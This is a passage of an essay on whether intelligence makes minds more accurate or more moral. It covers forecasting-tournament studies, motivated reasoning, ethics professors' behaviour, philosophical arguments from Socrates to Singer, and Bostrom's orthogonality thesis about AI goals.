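Nobody can reduce the first part, which is due to chance. The second part is the penalty for misjudging the odds, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. Making the forecast bolder or more timid would not improve that expected score, so attitude to risk does not distort the score.

The volunteers averaged 0.30, while spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53. Differences in their skill also lasted. Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, and the two groups stayed about half an SD apart for the rest of the tournament, whereas a gap due to luck alone would have closed.

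### What accurate forecasters have in common

Before each season, the volunteers completed a short matrix test, some reflection puzzles and a quiz on current affairs, and described how they like to think. Lower Brier scores mean more accurate forecasts, so the signs in the table are reversed so that positive numbers indicate greater accuracy.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Matrix test (fluid ability) | 0.23 |
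| Three reflection puzzles | 0.15 |
| Political knowledge (two yearly quizzes) | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Open-mindedness, meaning a readiness to look for evidence against one's own view | 0.10 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| How often a person revised her forecasts | 0.49 |

The correlation between ability and forecasting accuracy is 0.23, which means that the more able of two forecasters is also the more accurate 57% of the time. Ability is much less strongly related to most measures of kindness. The 0.23 is probably an underestimate. Allowing for noise in the two measures raises it to about 0.29, and the volunteers also had a narrow range of ability, since they all had degrees and did about as well on the reflection puzzles as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

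Effort seems to matter more than ability, although part of the large correlation between revising forecasts and accuracy is nearly automatic, because a forecaster who returns to a question a week before it closes has seen more news than one who answered it three months earlier and never looked again. Abler people also tended to revise more, which explains part of the relation between ability and accuracy. But they were more accurate even on their first forecasts, before any revising.

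Training and teamwork are the only measures in the table that the researchers assigned at random, so they are the only ones we can confidently call causes of accuracy. The training was a short set of lessons on techniques such as asking how often similar events had happened in the past. Teams of about 15 shared articles and criticised one another's reasoning. A person of ordinary ability may therefore gain more accuracy by joining a good team than by being 1 SD abler and working alone.

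The relation with ability also weakened over time, from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues had reasoned that it would weaken if practice narrowed the differences between people. The volunteers saw their own scores throughout, and the less able ones may have used them to catch up.

Finding good forecasters in this way takes months or years, so researchers have looked for a quicker method. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), by a team mostly from the Forecasting Research Institute, presents tests that choose each question based on the person's earlier answers, avoiding questions that are far too easy or too hard. In a second, independent dataset, the scores were closely related to how well people forecast events that the researchers had not used to build the tests. Such tests should help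 an organisation pick forecasters, but they cannot replace tracking how accurate people's forecasts turn out to be.

### Numbers people would rather not believe

People in the tournament wanted to be accurate and had little to lose by changing their minds, which is often not true of people arguing publicly about risk. Dan Kahan, an American law professor, and his colleagues reported in 2012 that more numerate Americans disagreed more about the dangers of climate change than less numerate ones did. If ability simply made people better at judging risk, the more numerate should have agreed more.

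Kahan's team followed this up with an experiment, reported in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. People saw the results of an invented study and had to say what it showed. The numbers below are made up, but the problem works the same way.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the skin cream | 200 | 80 |
| Did not use it | 90 | 20 |

People did better without the cream: 71% of those who used it improved (200 out of 280), compared with 82% of those who did not use it (90 out of 110). Readers can wrongly conclude that the cream works because 200 is the largest number in the table. Other participants saw the same figures labelled as the results of a study on whether a gun-control ban affects crime.

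The more numerate participants did much better on the skin cream problem. On the gun ban problem, answers split along political lines and became less accurate, and the split was widest among the most numerate. Kahan's team concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively. Someone who likes the tempting answer accepts it, while someone who dislikes it keeps looking for a mistake, which only a numerate person can find. This would be an example of intelligent people using their intelligence to defend what they already believe, a possibility raised in the previous section.

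Intelligence could widen the political split on such problems and still make people better informed. Suppose that less numerate people get 30% of the problems right when the correct answer suits their politics and 20% when it does not, and that numerate people get 70% and 45%. The gap is 10 points in the first group and 25 in the second, but the numerate people are more accurate on both kinds of problem.

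### What survived the replications

Later studies have not reliably reproduced the finding. A preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues in 2021, with 3,000 participants, did not find the general pattern, according to *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*. In the newer study, numeracy and politics combined to affect answers when the correct conclusion was that crime had risen, but when the correct conclusion was that it had fallen, the result could have been chance.

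Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested five contentious issues on a large sample chosen to represent the American public. People read tables of data more accurately when the result suited their politics. This held even after the researchers controlled for prior beliefs, which matters because someone with good reasons to trust a policy may be right to doubt a single table that suggests otherwise. But more numerate people were more accurate whether or not the result suited their politics.

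Results on other topics are similar. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* found that people judged fictitious climate studies in line with their attitudes, and that more numerate people interpreted two such studies more accurately. The study could not determine whether numeracy made people more or less likely to favour their own side. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* tested 1,114 people with data on masks, vaccines and lockdowns and found no political bias, so there was none for numeracy to strengthen.

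People tend to read evidence in their own favour on some issues, and numeracy generally helps them read it correctly. The claim that numeracy makes this bias worse now has little support. That does not refute the 2012 result about climate change, because people form everyday opinions over years of choosing what to read and whom to believe. A numerate person could read each table fairly and still hold a lopsided view if people who agree with her picked most of the tables she sees.

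### The odds of extinction

Some possible disasters have never happened, so neither news nor practice shows how likely they are. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of disasters from nuclear war, engineered diseases, AI and other causes. Some were experts in these subjects, and the others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting questions that resolve within about two years. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the typical (median) answers.

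| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

In percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but ratios can be more informative for very small risks. According to figures quoted in the discussion below the announcement, the experts gave extinction through nuclear war a 0.55% chance and the superforecasters gave it 0.074%. The gap is only about half a percentage point, but the experts' estimate is more than seven times as high, a ratio at least as large as the one for extinction in general.

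The organisers gave the two groups four months to persuade others and paid them for succeeding, but few people changed their minds. Some participants blame the format. They had to argue in written comments, replies could take more than a week, and many of the notes were hasty. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation. People who methodically weighed the evidence should have moved closer to agreement, but people who look for confirmation of their existing views would not, especially when they need not fear being proved wrong. In support of this, those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only about the distant future and overestimated how worried others were.

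The experts and superforecasters also differed in more than knowledge and forecasting skill, which may help explain their disagreement. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated preventing extinction as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already feared extinction may have been more likely to become experts in it, or to accept the invitation to take part.

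Estimates this small can depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute expected the format to affect experts and superforecasters less, which is plausible, but nobody had tested it when he wrote.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

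The tournament also included questions about the next few years, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. AI progressed much faster than either group expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities both groups assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
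| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the average Brier score, where lower is better, is about 1.17 for the experts and about 1.64 for the superforecasters. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.5. The superforecasters did poorly here even though they had earned their title through years of accurate forecasting.

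However, the experts were further off on green technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. The experts also expected the cost of clean hydrogen to fall further than the superforecasters did, but it stayed well above both forecasts. The experts may have expected faster change in general, which was right for AI and wrong for carbon capture. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

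The institute had hoped these results would show whose estimates of long-term risk to trust, but those estimates were unrelated to people's accuracy on the near-term questions. The participants who were most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. When people make the same predictions about the next three years, the outcomes can't show which of them is right about the next 80.

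### When feedback never comes

The participants in this tournament were probably well above average in ability, like the volunteers in the earlier one, but the two groups differed in what they could learn from. Mellers and colleagues say that developing a skill takes an environment regular enough to learn from and plenty of chances to practise. Their volunteers had nearly 200 questions and constantly updated scores, whereas nobody can build up a track record of forecasting human extinction.

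Waiting until 2100 will not help much either. The typical expert gives humanity a 94% chance of surviving until then, and the typical superforecaster gives it 99%. If humanity does survive, someone who finds the two equally credible today should be only 51% confident in the superforecaster (0.99 / (0.99 + 0.94)). By contrast, an engineer who wants to know whether 6% or 1% of her pumps fail each year can usually get a good idea by watching a hundred of them for a year or two.

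An able person can still do useful work on such a question by checking that her estimates are consistent, noticing that a risk of 1% a year amounts to about 53% over 75 years, and finding the weak step in an argument. But these skills only help her reason from her assumptions to a conclusion. If she starts with the wrong assumptions, she won't find out from an accident or a Brier score.

The best substitute for feedback is probably to find nearer-term events on which the two sides disagree. One of the tournament's questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he does not, it will favour the superforecasters only slightly (0.99 to 0.91). Either result would be evidence about how quickly AI develops,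 and only indirectly about how dangerous it is.

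## Arguments that reason leads to good values

Studies of people cannot show how a mind far more intelligent than any human would behave. Some philosophers have tried to settle the question by argument instead. They claim that anyone who reasons well enough must arrive at good values, whatever their upbringing or feelings. If such an argument worked, it would apply to every mind that can reason, so it is useful to identify each argument's weakest premise.

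### Wrongdoing as ignorance

The oldest of these arguments comes from Socrates, as Plato portrays him in the dialogue *Protagoras* and other early works. In outline it runs:

1. Everyone wants what is best for themselves.
2. Doing wrong is always bad for the person who does it.
3. Therefore, anyone who does wrong is ignorant of what is best for them.

Most people would object that we often know what is best and give in to pleasure anyway. As Wolfsdorf (2020) explains in *The Ridiculousness of Being Overcome by Pleasure*, Socrates tries to show that this view leads to absurdity. He gets its supporters to agree that "good" just means pleasant in the long run and "bad" means painful. Suppose a man gets drunk although he knows that he will regret it. People say he did something bad because pleasure overcame him. But if pleasure is the good, they are saying that he did something bad because good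 overcame him, even though by his own reckoning there was too little of that good to outweigh the bad.

Socrates thinks the man has measured the pleasure and pain wrongly. Tonight's pleasure looks large because it is close, just as a nearby tree looks taller than a distant one. Suppose that drinking gives him 5 units of pleasure and the hangover 8 units of pain. If the hangover looks half its real size because it is a day away, it will seem like only 4 units, and he will drink. Someone who measured correctly would stop. The earlier finding that people with higher cognitive ability are more willing to wait for a larger reward fits this part of the account.

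Weakness of will is still a problem for Socrates' doctrine that nobody knowingly does wrong. A smoker may know the figures on lung cancer, want to quit, and light a cigarette. Socrates could answer that she doesn't really *know* that smoking is bad for her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*, his doctrine needs a standard of knowledge at least as strict as the one for professional expertise. But if knowledge only counts when it controls behaviour, the doctrine becomes true by definition, and a highly intelligent person may never have such knowledge.

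The second premise is weaker still. A man who forges his aunt's will to get her house may have measured his own pleasures and pains accurately. His cousins' loss doesn't enter the calculation because it isn't his. Socrates believed that wrongdoing damages the soul as disease damages the body, but the forger can doubt this without making any mistake in reasoning. Socrates may not have accepted the argument himself. Some scholars think he was only pointing out an awkward consequence of what Protagoras, a professional teacher, had said about virtue.

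### How ethics professors behave

If knowing what is right made people good, ethics professors should behave better than other professors. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have tested whether they do. In 2009 they surveyed professors in five American states and received 573 replies, from ethicists, other philosophers and professors of other subjects. They also sent professors emails that seemed to come from students. The table uses figures from Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), *The Behavior of Ethicists*, and some from an earlier draft, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011).

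| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought it bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Said they ate such meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Thought a typical professor should give something to charity | 91% | 76% | 75% |
| Said they gave at least 3% of their income | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Thought it bad not to be registered as an organ donor | 60% | 56% | 42% |
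| Said they were registered | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Answered the emails | 62% | 59% | 58% |

Ethicists held stricter opinions on several subjects but mostly behaved like everyone else. They voted as often as other professors. At conferences, they were about as likely as others to talk during a lecture, leave their cups behind and avoid the registration fee. Of the 18 measures, 15 showed no clear difference and the two on charity gave mixed results. The last measure found that ethics books were missing from university libraries more often than other philosophy books (8.5% against 5.7% of those off the shelf), but a count of missing books cannot show who took them.

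Many of these comparisons were too small to detect a modest difference, so Schwitzgebel and Rust also pooled them. Ethicists fell short of the norm in 20.8% of 8,477 observations and other philosophers in 21.1% of 9,568. The margin of error runs from ethicists doing 1.5 percentage points better to 0.8 points worse. That rules out a large difference in this mixture of behaviours, though much of the mixture consists of observations from the emails and the conference studies.

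Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey gives another reason to distrust people's descriptions of themselves. Of 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email and had received all three of the invented ones, only 31% had answered all three.

The ethicists' ordinary behaviour has several possible explanations. Moral reflection may have no effect, or it may improve people about as often as it gives them excuses. Ethicists might also have started out worse than their colleagues and reasoned their way up to average. The studies cannot separate these explanations because they compare existing groups of people. They also provide little evidence about cognitive ability, since professors of ethics and professors of chemistry are probably about equally able. They do test whether people with much more practice in moral reasoning behave better in everyday life, and among these professors they did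 not.

Surveys elsewhere have found similar results. *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Hou, Ding and Yu, 2022) reports that ethicists in mainland China did not differ from other professors on most issues, and that a study in German-speaking countries had found ethicists no better on average. Vegetarianism was an exception in both places, as ethicists held stricter views and reported diets that matched them. However, only 8% of the Chinese professors replied, and ethicists were about three times as likely to reply as the others.

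### What a rational agent has to accept

Immanuel Kant tried to derive morality from what it means to act for a reason, without claiming that wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer. In his view, a rational agent must be able to want everyone to follow the principle she acts on. Suppose a woman borrows money by promising to repay it, but doesn't intend to. If everyone made such promises, nobody would believe them and she could not borrow. Her plan therefore depends on other people keeping a rule that she breaks, but she may be content with that. She contradicts herself only if she must already accept that rules for others apply to her, which is the moral attitude Kant needed to establish.

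The American philosopher Alan Gewirth worked out a more detailed version in *Reason and Morality* (1978). It begins with the claim that an agent acts for purposes, which no agent can deny. The steps below follow the outline in Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021), except for the final stage, which comes from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*.

1. I act for some purpose.
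2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so I regard them as necessary goods.
4. I must have freedom and well-being.
5. I have a right to them, so other people ought not to interfere.
6. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes.
7. Every other agent therefore has the same right, and I ought not to interfere with theirs.

The first four steps are plausible, at least if "good" means only that I want to achieve the purpose. Most of the problems are in the move from step 4 to step 5. Gewirth defends this move by supposing the opposite, that other people are allowed to take away my freedom. It would then be acceptable for me not to have it. But I have agreed that I *must* have it, so I would be contradicting myself.

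The contradiction depends on using "must" in two senses. In step 4 it means that I can't get what I want without freedom. To contradict the claim that others may interfere, it would have to mean that interfering is wrong. A chess player must keep her queen if she wants to win, but her opponent has no duty to leave it alone. She can say "I must keep my queen" and "you may take it" without contradicting herself.

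Gewirth replies in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?* that the right in step 5 is only "prudential", meaning that the agent claims it for the sake of her own purposes. It becomes a moral right when she admits that all other agents have it too. This makes step 5 easier to accept but step 7 harder. In chess, both players have to protect their queens, and each can see that the other does, but this gives neither a reason to spare the other's queen.

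A very able person might also claim that she has rights because she is intelligent, and that less intelligent people therefore lack them. Gewirth has a better answer to this claim, which is that she would still need her freedom if she were less intelligent, so her need comes from being an agent rather than from being intelligent. But this answer only helps if needing something gives her a right to it.

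Christine Korsgaard, another American philosopher in Kant's tradition, tries to show that other people's reasons are also reasons for me. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) she argues that our purposes matter to us only because we value our own humanity, and that we must then value humanity in others too. One objection is that each person could value only her own. Korsgaard answers that reasons are public, like the meanings of words. If I shout "stop, you're hurting me", you hear a reason to stop and not just a noise. Most people do respond this way. But a torturer can understand why his victim wants him to stop and still carry on, and it is not obvious that he has made a logical error.

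Beyleveld (2011), a sympathetic reader of Gewirth, acknowledges in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights* that Gewirth's claim met "widespread scepticism". He argues more modestly that anyone who already believes human beings are equal in dignity and rights should interpret those rights as Gewirth did. This could still be useful to a court, but it assumes the value that Gewirth's original argument was supposed to establish. By contrast, *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* defends the core of the original argument.

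### Moral facts and the motive to act on them

Moral realism is the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anybody thinks, much as a bridge is safe or unsafe whatever its engineers think. It suggests a simpler argument:

1. There are moral facts.
2. Better reasoners discover more of the facts, including the moral ones.
3. A rational agent who sees that she ought to do something is moved to do it.
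4. Therefore, better reasoners behave better.

Philosophers disagree about the first premise, and the second does not follow from it. Moral judgements, unlike forecasts, are not checked against outcomes, so an able person who starts with a false moral assumption may apply it more thoroughly instead of correcting it. But good reasoners should be better at noticing when two of their principles conflict or when an opinion depends on a factual mistake, so a cautious version of the second premise is reasonable.

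The third premise is the most disputed, and without it a superb reasoner could know every moral fact and ignore them all. Thomas Nagel defended something close to it in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) by comparing altruism with prudence. Suppose a woman learns that she will have a terrible toothache next month unless she sees a dentist now. She has a reason to book an appointment even if she doesn't care today about next month, because her future self is just as real as her present self. Nagel argues that other people are equally real, so their toothaches also give her a reason to act. In his view, seeing this can motivate her without any separate desire to be kind.

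Russ Shafer-Landau likewise holds in *Moral Realism* (2003) that a moral belief can motivate someone by itself, although he allows that exhaustion or depression may prevent it. This claim is too weak for the argument, because someone motivated by a moral belief may still act on a stronger wish.

Their opponents mostly follow David Hume, who held that reason cannot move anyone without a desire. On this view, the woman books the appointment because she already cares about her future, and a creature without that concern would be unmoved by the same information. The philosopher David Brink has argued that we can easily imagine an "amoralist", someone who understands that an act is wrong and doesn't care.

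Defenders of the third premise can respond to the amoralist in two ways. They can say that she doesn't truly believe the act is wrong and knows only that other people call it wrong. This resembles Socrates' reply about the smoker and has the same drawback. Or they can say that she is irrational, because a rational agent responds to reasons and she ignores a strong one.

The second reply may be correct, but it changes what the argument is about. If being rational includes responding to moral reasons, the third premise is true by definition. But a mind could still excel at proofs, forecasts and matrix puzzles, the skills that make up cognitive ability, without being rational in that sense. The argument would then show that a fully rational mind is good, but not that an intelligent one is. The orthogonality thesis relies on this difference between intelligence and rationality.

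Human evidence bears only slightly on whether reason leads to good values. Schwitzgebel and Rust found that 27% of the ethicists who thought eating meat was bad had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 52% of the other ethicists. Their convictions may have changed what they ate, or people who don't much like meat may find it easier to condemn. Psychopathy had no meaningful relation with cognitive ability in the pooled studies, so people can evidently be intelligent and largely untroubled by the harm they do. The studies don't show whether such people fail to see that the harm is wrong or see it and don't care.

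### Reasoning and the expanding circle

Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher, gives a less abstract account in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He starts from biology. Evolution has left many animals with a tendency to help their relatives and others who return favours, but humans can also reason about whom to help. His argument is roughly this:

1. People who live in a group have to justify their conduct to one another.
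2. "It is good for me" justifies nothing to anyone else, so they need reasons that give everyone's interests equal weight.
3. Someone who accepts such reasons inside her group has no good reason to stop at its edge.
4. Reasoning therefore tends to widen concern, from the family to the nation, to all of humanity, and to any animal that can suffer.

Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because a person who steps on may be carried further than she meant to go. For example, a man who objects when a rich neighbour ignores his interests may find that his objection also applies to how he treats foreigners.

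The argument depends most on the first premise. People need to justify themselves only to those whose cooperation or good opinion they want. A slave owner had to satisfy other slave owners, not the people he enslaved, and some owners produced elaborate defences of slavery for that audience. A mind that needed nothing from anybody would have even less reason to give impartial justifications. The third premise can also be challenged, because people can give reasons for favouring their own group. They might say, for example, that fellow citizens pay for one another's schools and defend one another in war.

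Singer later helped to test whether moral arguments change behaviour. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,332 students to a class on the ethics of eating meat or one on giving to charity. Each student read an article and discussed it for 50 minutes. The researchers examined campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that included meat fell from 52% to 45% after the class on meat and stayed at 52% after the class on charity.

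In that experiment all the teaching assistants for the meat class were vegetarians, and students could watch a film about factory farming, so something other than the argument may have influenced them. The same three philosophers used a wider mix of teachers in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023) and showed the film to only half the groups. The share of students who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no clear difference between those who had and had not seen the film. Meat's share of the larger purchases fell from 51% to 42%. However, only 113 students had usable receipts, and the effect may have been greater among those who saw the film.

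These results make it hard to argue that moral argument never affects conduct. But the sacrifice was small, a burger at lunch, and most of the students' purchases did not change. The experiments also tested the effect of hearing an argument rather than the ability to follow one. If Singer is right, students who reason better should have changed their purchases more, and the researchers could test this by comparing the receipts with exam scores.

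### Rising test scores and falling violence

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, applied Singer's idea to history in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He argues that violence has declined over the centuries and that better reasoning is one of the causes, along with stronger governments and more trade. Part of his evidence is the Flynn effect, the rise in average intelligence test scores during the twentieth century, by about three IQ points per decade in many countries. According to a review on Big Think, Pinker thinks that people became better at stepping back from their own point of view and framing their ideas in more universal terms, and he suggests that this produced a "moral Flynn effect".

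Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?* notes that Pinker wrote only that "the idea is not crazy". The essay makes the bolder claim that better abstract reasoning has specifically improved how people think about strangers. Someone used to classing dogs and rabbits together as mammals, for instance, may find it easier to class foreigners and neighbours together as people.

The rise in scores was probably not a rise in general ability. At three points a decade, a person of average ability in 1920 would score only 76 by the standards of 2000, low enough to have trouble with ordinary schoolwork, and it is not believable that half the people of 1920 were at or below that level. The gains were also largest on abstract tests such as matrices and much smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic. In the Australian values study, concern for others correlated with verbal ability and not with abstract reasoning,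 which counts against a reply Pinker could make, that abstract thinking is the part that matters for morality.

The timing also fits the argument poorly. Violence had been falling for centuries before the first intelligence test, and the murder rate in the United States roughly doubled between 1960 and 1980 while scores were rising. Judging by the Swedish conviction records, men one SD above average in ability are a third to a half less likely to have been convicted of violence. If that relation held between generations, fifty years of rising scores should have produced a fall in violence of the same size, which would have been easy to notice. The relation between ability and violence among people at one time may not hold between generations.

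The recent record on war is too short to establish much. If wars as terrible as the Second World War broke out at random, once a century on average, the chance of getting through the 66 years from 1945 to 2011 without one would be about 52%. Schneier on Security's *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* (2017) accepts that violence has declined over the long term but points out that we cannot use this trend to predict whether next year will be better or worse than this one.

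Some of what Pinker counts as moral progress is also open to dispute. In *Swords into Syllogisms*, a mixed review, Hendrickson (2013) observes that Pinker welcomes the erosion of family, tribe, tradition and religion. A reader who values those things could accept all of Pinker's figures on murder and still deny that people have become better overall.

### Greater powers without better motives

If reason reliably improved people's values, making people more intelligent would be among the safest things we could do. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, two philosophers who have written together about human enhancement, argued in 2008 that it could be among the most dangerous. They had in mind drugs or genetic changes that improve thinking. Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, summarises their concern, which amounts to this argument:

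1. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science, including the science behind weapons.
2. A small minority of people would use such weapons to cause enormous harm.
3. Making people more intelligent does not remove that minority.
4. Therefore, cognitive enhancement is dangerous unless people's morals improve as well.

A rough calculation shows why a small minority matters. Suppose that in any given year, one person in ten million would use a weapon capable of ending civilisation if they could make one. The annual risk is 0.01% if 1,000 people can make one, and 63% if ten million can. Halving the share who would use it still leaves a risk of 39% in the second case. A society could therefore become more intelligent and kinder on average and still be in much more danger, because the danger depends on the worst few people and how much harm they can do.

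Persson and Savulescu concluded that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement, which might mean drugs or genetic changes that make people more altruistic or just. The British philosopher John Harris disagreed. He holds that moral decisions are largely intellectual, so someone who reasons better about what to do has already improved morally. Racism, for example, depends partly on false beliefs about other groups, which education can correct. According to Verkiel, Harris also objects that a treatment that merely suppressed bad emotions would undermine people's freedom. Harris had long supported human enhancement in general, but according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he is more cautious about moral enhancement in *How to Be Good*.

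In their reply, *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) say that effective moral enhancement presupposes moral reasoning. A person who has become more sympathetic still has to work out what would help. Both sides now think that good conduct takes reasoning, but they still differ about whether better reasoning is enough.

Other philosophers doubt that intellectual and moral improvement can be separated. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* argues that part of what makes a mind work well is itself morally good. Intellectual honesty is a plausible example, because a scientist who can't admit mistakes will make more of them. But an intellectually honest person doesn't necessarily care about other people, since even a poisoner benefits from being honest with himself about whether his method works.

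There is also a practical objection. Harris points out that waiting for moral enhancement could delay discoveries that save lives. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that it could delay moral enhancement too, because scientists would have to invent it.

The disagreement looks smaller once we separate accidental harm from deliberate harm. Harris's case is strong for accidental harm, since people with higher cognitive ability forecast more accurately and may have fewer accidents, and someone who understands how a virus spreads is less likely to release it carelessly. Persson and Savulescu worry about someone who wants to release the virus, and understanding it better would help that person.

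## The argument that any level of intelligence can serve any goal

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume held that we use reason to discover what is true and how to get what we want, but that what we want depends on our desires. On this view, someone who wants to release a deadly virus, and knows exactly what it would do, need not be making any mistake in reasoning. Reasoning could reveal that a virus was harmless or that a plan would fail, but not that wanting people dead is an error, because a desire, unlike a belief, is neither true nor false. Hume gave a more extreme example himself, claiming that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

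If Hume was right, Kant and Gewirth could not have derived morality from reason alone. Philosophers still disagree about that, so it matters how much of Hume's view the orthogonality thesis depends on.

### Bostrom's thesis and its limits

Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, with artificial intelligence in mind. Orthogonal lines are at right angles, like the axes of a graph. Bostrom claims that if one axis shows intelligence and the other shows final goals, a possible mind exists at more or less every point. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is narrower than what human ability tests measure, since a large vocabulary, for instance, counts only if it helps a mind predict and plan.

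Bostrom warns against imagining intelligent machines as clever people. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the range of possible minds. Evolution gave both hunger, fear and an interest in other people. A machine need not have any of these, and its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach or calculate the digits of pi.

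The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to look up. He also drops the idea that intelligence and goals can "freely vary", and claims only that highly intelligent agents with almost any other goal can exist.

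Hume's theory would support the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate people by themselves, a mind might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or be highly intelligent without ever forming them. It might also work so differently from ours that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence.

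### Why no goal is excluded

The core of the argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Intelligence is skill at predicting what will happen and planning how to bring things about.
2. An intelligent mind can therefore work out which actions would lead to a given result.
3. The answer doesn't depend on whether anyone wants that result.
4. A mind could therefore use the same skill to pursue any result that it can describe.
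5. So intelligence does not exclude any describable goal.

The third step is easy to accept. A navigation system will find the same quickest route to a hospital for a surgeon as for someone who plans to blow the hospital up.

The argument begins by defining intelligence. If being intelligent includes choosing good goals, the thesis is false by definition. Armstrong accepts that some readers will find his version too obvious to need defending. But changing the definition would not remove the practical question of whether a mind could be superb at predicting and planning without having good values.

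The fourth step needs more support, because a mind that can work out how to do something may be unable to want it. Armstrong's best argument for this step involves an "oracle", a machine that accurately predicts the results of any action but does nothing else. If someone could build one, they could connect it to a much simpler machine with any goal they liked. The simple machine would use the oracle to predict the result of each of its options, then pick the one that served its goal best. Together, the two would make a highly intelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who denies this would have to say that only agents with certain goals can get good predictions.

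Armstrong makes a similar point about people. Someone holding a gun to your head could make you fill in forms or walk dogs all day, and you would do it as intelligently as you do anything else. The example shows that human skill can serve almost any purpose, but not that you could come to want to fill in forms for its own sake, because your final goal would still be to stay alive. He suggests that a designer could build the gunman and the victim into one machine, with one part setting the task and punishing the other for failure.

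A more theoretical argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns to maximise whatever reward signal it receives. The model does not restrict what the reward is for. No computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong imagines an equally capable agent trying to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If no such machine were possible, even a designer with unlimited intelligence would fail, and so would a whole society that worked on the problem for a million years, which Armstrong finds incredible.

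These arguments make the thesis very plausible for minds that could exist in principle. Armstrong claims only to have made it more likely that the thesis also holds for machines people could build. A method of building highly intelligent machines might be unable to produce some goals, just as breeding can produce many kinds of dog but not one with wings.

### Possible, easy to build or common

People often confuse the thesis with two stronger claims.

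| Claim | What would refute it | Do Bostrom and Armstrong need it? |
|---|---|---|
| A highly intelligent mind could have almost any final goal | Showing that intelligence rules out a large class of goals | Yes |
| Minds with different goals are equally easy to build | Showing that some goals are harder to build in than others | No |
| Intelligence and goodness are statistically unrelated | Finding a correlation between them | No |

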